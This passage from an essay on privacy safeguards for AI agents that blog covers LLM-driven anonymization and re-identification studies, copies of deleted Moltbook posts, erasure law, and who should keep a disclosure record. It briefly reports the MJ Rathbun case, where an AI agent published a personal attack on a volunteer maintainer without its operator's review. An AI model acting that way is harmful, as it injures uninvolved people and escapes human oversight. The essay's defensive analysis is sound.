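1. The attacker reads the text and tries to infer eight attributes of the author: age, sex, location, occupation, education, relationship status, income and place of birth.
2. The editor receives the text and the attacker's reasoning, and removes or blurs the clues the attacker relied on.
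3. The attacker tries again on the new version. The loop ends when it can no longer infer anything or after a fixed number of rounds.

This catches clues that contain no obvious personal detail. In one of the researchers' examples, a commenter remembers walking over to see the "left shark" after their final exams. An entity detector would find no place name to mask, but the phrase refers to a dancer in the halftime show of the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, so the commenter lived there.

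Staab and colleagues tested the method on 426 real Reddit profiles. GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7% of the labelled attributes from the original comments, 66.3% from versions processed by Microsoft's commercial masking tool, and 41.6% from versions produced by five rounds of guided rewriting. An editor without the attacker's feedback was less effective after five rounds than the guided editor was after two.

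The location results are the most encouraging for keeping the anonymity set large. After three rounds of rewriting, GPT-4 could still infer the right country in 46.1% of cases but the right city in only 1.3%, compared with 24.6% for cities after masking. The rewriting mostly removed the details that fit few people. Fifty participants found the rewritten texts far more readable than the masked ones, and each round cost less than 3.5 cents per comment.

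But the researchers measured attributes, not names, and their attacker had no web access. They acknowledge that a stronger attacker, or one with background knowledge, might still succeed. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* tested stronger attackers on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews that an agent had already linked to a particular person or small group. Three models with web search tried to identify the interviewees from protected versions. The last column shows how much of the content survived, measured by whether a model could still recover pairs that each joined a fact about an interviewee with something they had said.

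| Protection | Interviews re-identified, out of 53 | Content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| Staab and colleagues' loop | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, same eight attributes | 8 to 14 | 72.7% |
| AURA, attributes chosen for each interview | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |

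Guided rewriting left about a fifth of the interviewees identifiable. AURA, the paper's own system, starts with the same loop but uses it only to find risky passages. It then writes several replacements for them, discards any that are too specific, and picks the version that reveals least. With the same eight attributes and model, AURA protected people about as well as the original loop and kept more of the content.

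Most of the extra protection came from better choices about what to hide. Before each interview was rewritten, a model with web search read it and added any other details that could identify that person to the list of things to hide. A fixed list of eight attributes would not include the tester's heron icon, but a search agent might find the same drawing elsewhere.

These results come from a small sample, and AURA offers no formal guarantee. Rewriting can also change the meaning. Human raters judged 86.9% of 122 AURA rewrites faithful to the original, and a blog that published the other 13% would contain errors about real people. Formal privacy noise was no alternative, because at its strictest setting it made everyone unidentifiable but preserved none of the content. The newer *GRASP* (2026) trains a single model to rewrite, attack and judge usefulness, which could make the loop easier to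 run.

All of these systems work on one document at a time. For the birdwatching blog, the simulated attacker would have to read the draft together with every earlier post about the tester, but the editor could change only the draft. Rewording the draft will not help if the earlier posts already identify the tester.

### What remains after a post is deleted

If the operator deleted the post that named Brackwater Optics, k would rise again, but only for later readers who see just the blog. Anyone who had already read or copied the post would still know the employer, so k would not change for them.

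Programs now copy posts within minutes. Moltbook, a site like Reddit where AI agents post and comment, opened in January 2026. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checked the site for new posts every two minutes. By mid-April it had collected 2.6 million, which the researchers republished in their original form under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. They estimate that the program collected nearly all posts in March and April, but less than 10% on the busiest day in February.

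*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) released another dataset, with about 93% of the posts from Moltbook's first 61 days. Brach, Beltoft and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, published a third collection, of 232,000 posts, after running software to remove personal information. The software detected passwords and access keys that agents had posted. An agent's owner who deleted a revealing post from Moltbook would have no way to remove it from every downloaded copy.

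Deletion can even draw attention to a post. Minaei, Mondal and colleagues (2017), in *Forgetting the Forgotten with Lethe*, point out that someone who saves a site twice can compare the copies and look only at what has disappeared. By August 2017, one service offered more than 942 million deleted Reddit comments. They propose that platforms hide ordinary posts at random for a while, so that a missing post no longer implies a deletion. In simulations with Twitter data, posts stayed visible 95% of the time, and fewer than one in five of the posts that an observer flagged as deleted had actually been deleted, even if the observer waited 90 days. They concede that this works less well against someone watching one particular person.

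AI search results are another kind of copy. Chen and colleagues, who measured how cheaply an agent can profile a named person, also looked at recent leaks and found that AI tools often still showed profiles, including phone numbers, after the original posts were gone.

The law doesn't fully solve this. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, but according to *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026), it doesn't specify how far a deletion must reach. A deletion request is also information about the person it concerns. Swedish regulators fined Google €7 million for passing requests to remove search results on to the websites that had published the content. They found that Google had no legal basis for doing so and that it could violate the person's privacy.

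### Leaving room for later posts and other readers

Because k can't recover, a filter that allows every post down to the limit will soon have nothing left to allow. Suppose the operator expects to publish m more facts about the tester, each of which fits a share s of the people who remain. To finish with at least K people, the filter needs

*k now ≥ K ÷ s^m*

With K = 20 and two more facts that each fit one person in five, k has to be at least 500 today. The first post would pass because it leaves 2,000 people, but the second would fail because it leaves 40. An operator who can't predict future posts could instead limit the bits revealed per month, for example to a quarter of the total.

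The limit also has to allow for facts the blog never publishes. A limit of 20 people can leave a reader only 4.3 bits of information short of identifying the tester, because log2(20) is 4.3. The tester's age carries 5.3 bits, so a reader who already knows it, perhaps from a birthday card at work, could identify the tester even if the blog never mentioned it and always kept to its limit.

A higher limit helps against strangers who know one or two extra facts, but it does little against colleagues once the employer is public, since they may know dozens. The only protection against colleagues is not to name the employer.

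Posts by others cause the same difficulty. A second agent might write release notes for the app on another site and mention that the tester is 41 and lives in Lower Quay, while the blog mentions only Brackwater. Each agent's filter would let its own post through, just as a single filter would if it had split the tester's record in two. The tester may also post about the app. A filter can search the web for such pages, but it can't read private groups or hear conversations at the harbour baths.

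### Who should keep the disclosure record?

Three parties could run a filter with memory, and each sees a different part of what readers see.

| Who keeps the record | What they can see | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's operator | Every draft on every site, and the private chat that shows who each fact is about | Posts by other people and their agents |
| The company that provides the model | Requests from many operators | Work done with other companies' models, and often what was finally published |
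| The platform that hosts the posts | Everything that all accounts publish there | Other sites, and the private chat |

The operator is in the best position to match facts to people, which is the hardest step, and can stop a post before anyone reads it. But an operator who doesn't read an agent's posts may not bother to filter them either, and MJ Rathbun's operator didn't read the attack on Shambaugh before it went out. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, holds organisations responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate, but warns that agents make it harder to settle who controls the data and who processes it for someone else. It is even harder to hold an anonymous hobbyist to account.

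A model provider could impose the same rule on thousands of careless operators. But MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several providers, so none of them could have kept a full record. Nobody oversees a model that runs on the operator's own computer.

Providers have begun to keep some history for their most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse is visible only across many requests, so by default the company keeps prompts and replies for at least 30 days and then deletes them, with exceptions for investigations and legal duties. That is too short for a disclosure record, which has to last as long as the posts do. Anthropic's automated checks look for serious misuse, such as cyberattacks, and don't count how many people fit a description.

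Two recent designs separate checking data from storing it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated monitoring of data that stays in the customer's cloud account, with any alerts going to the customer's staff. In OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer holds either the content or the keys that unlock it, and OpenAI learns only the type and severity of any risk its software finds. A disclosure record could work the same way. The operator would store it, and another party's software would read it and return only a verdict, so a careless operator couldn't quietly raise or lower the estimate.

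A platform sees more of its own site than anyone else does, so it could notice that two agents had each revealed half of what a reader needs to identify someone. But it would have to keep a record of everyone that any account mentions, including people who have never used the site. That would be much more personal information than one project's list of volunteers.

### A file on people who never agreed to one

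Even the small list is a file on people who didn't ask for it, and it may rank them by how easy they are to identify. It probably counts as personal data under the GDPR, because its purpose is to track how identifiable someone is.

The operator can limit the damage by storing as little as possible. The filter needs the facts that the blog has published, but not the other facts the agent learned from the chat. It could even keep only a random code for each person with a list of the posts that mention them, then work out the facts again before each new post. A thief would get an index to public posts, although it would still show which posts are about the same person. Storing only numbers, such as "employer, 9 bits", would hide more, but the filter then couldn't tell whether "works with lenses" repeats a known fact or adds a new one.

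Few people should have access to the filter's memory. The agent doesn't need access, and a reviewer needs to see only the entries for the person in the draft. The table that links the codes to real accounts should be kept separately, under its own key.

Deletion is the hardest part. If the tester asks the operator to erase the record and the operator does, the filter will have no record that the blog has named Brackwater, and the next revealing post will pass. The safest response is probably to replace the whole record with one instruction never to write about this person. The operator would still have to keep a little data to recognise them, and should explain why.

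If the operator does erase something, it has to erase every copy. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* reports that French regulators fined the retailer Brico Privé €500,000 for deactivating accounts instead of deleting them when their owners asked for deletion. *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019) notes that it is difficult to guarantee the removal of every copy, particularly from caches and backups. A disclosure record also leaves traces in reviewers' notes and in the logs of any model that read it, so the operator needs to know where these are before the first deletion request arrives.

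### When identifying someone is the point

Suppose the birdwatching blog criticises the mayor of Port Ellery for a plan to drain a marsh. Only one person is mayor, so k is 1, and a filter that required k to be at least 20 would block the post. It would also block a review that named a field guide's author and a correction that credited the scientist who spotted the mistake. A rule based on k alone would protect powerful people from criticism and deprive others of credit.

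The right to be forgotten raises the same conflict. *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* notes that it can clash with the public's right to information, an objection raised by Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia. Whether it is right to save deleted posts can depend on whose they are. Politwoops saved more than a million tweets deleted by politicians, which helps voters see what those politicians once said, but saving a private person's deleted posts helps stalkers.

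The MJ Rathbun case involved both interests. Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog that he had asked GitHub, where the agent submitted its code, to preserve a public record by not deleting the agent's account. But he withheld the clues he had found about the operator's identity, so readers could study what the agent had done without knowing where its operator lived.

A filter can make a similar distinction by checking details against what the public needs to know, as the EU court did with OLAF's press release. By that test, the post about the marsh needs the mayor's office, decision and perhaps name, but not the mayor's street or children's school. The filter would drop the limit on k for what people do in a public role, and keep the rule against helping strangers find them.

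Someone other than the agent should decide who has a public role. MJ Rathbun treated Shambaugh, a volunteer who had closed a code request, as fair game for a personal attack. Software maintainers make decisions that others may reasonably criticise, so a sensible rule would have allowed a post about the decision. It is harder to say whether the rule should have allowed a headline with Shambaugh's full name, so a post like that should wait for a human reviewer.

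### How strict should the limit be?

The main argument for a strict setting is that an operator who withholds a harmless fact can publish it later, but one who publishes a harmful fact can't take it back. The gap between older and newer models in the tests by Wen and Li suggests that the danger also grows after publication, as models improve. A setting that is strict enough for today's models may be too lax for next year's, which will be able to read the same posts.

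Strict limits also harm people. They delay criticism until it no longer matters, remove the details that make a report credible, and prevent volunteers from being thanked. They send more drafts to reviewers, who may start approving everything. An operator who finds the filter too intrusive can switch it off, leaving everyone unprotected. The estimate of k can also overstate the risk from strangers.

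A permissive setting still leaves a risk of accusing the wrong person. When Wen and Li's agents had the right name in their search results but didn't choose it, they named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time. If nine people fit the posts about the tester, eight of them could receive messages meant for the tester.

A single minimum k for the whole blog would be too strict for the mayor and too lax for the tester. The tester has asked for anonymity, and readers lose almost nothing if the blog never mentions where they work. A minimum of 500 or more is reasonable for the tester, and so is a short list of approved facts with everything else blocked. A minimum makes no sense for the mayor's public decisions. Most of the people an agent mentions are in between, and many of them would be happy to be thanked by name. The operator can ask them before the agent writes about them, and let them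 change their minds about future posts.
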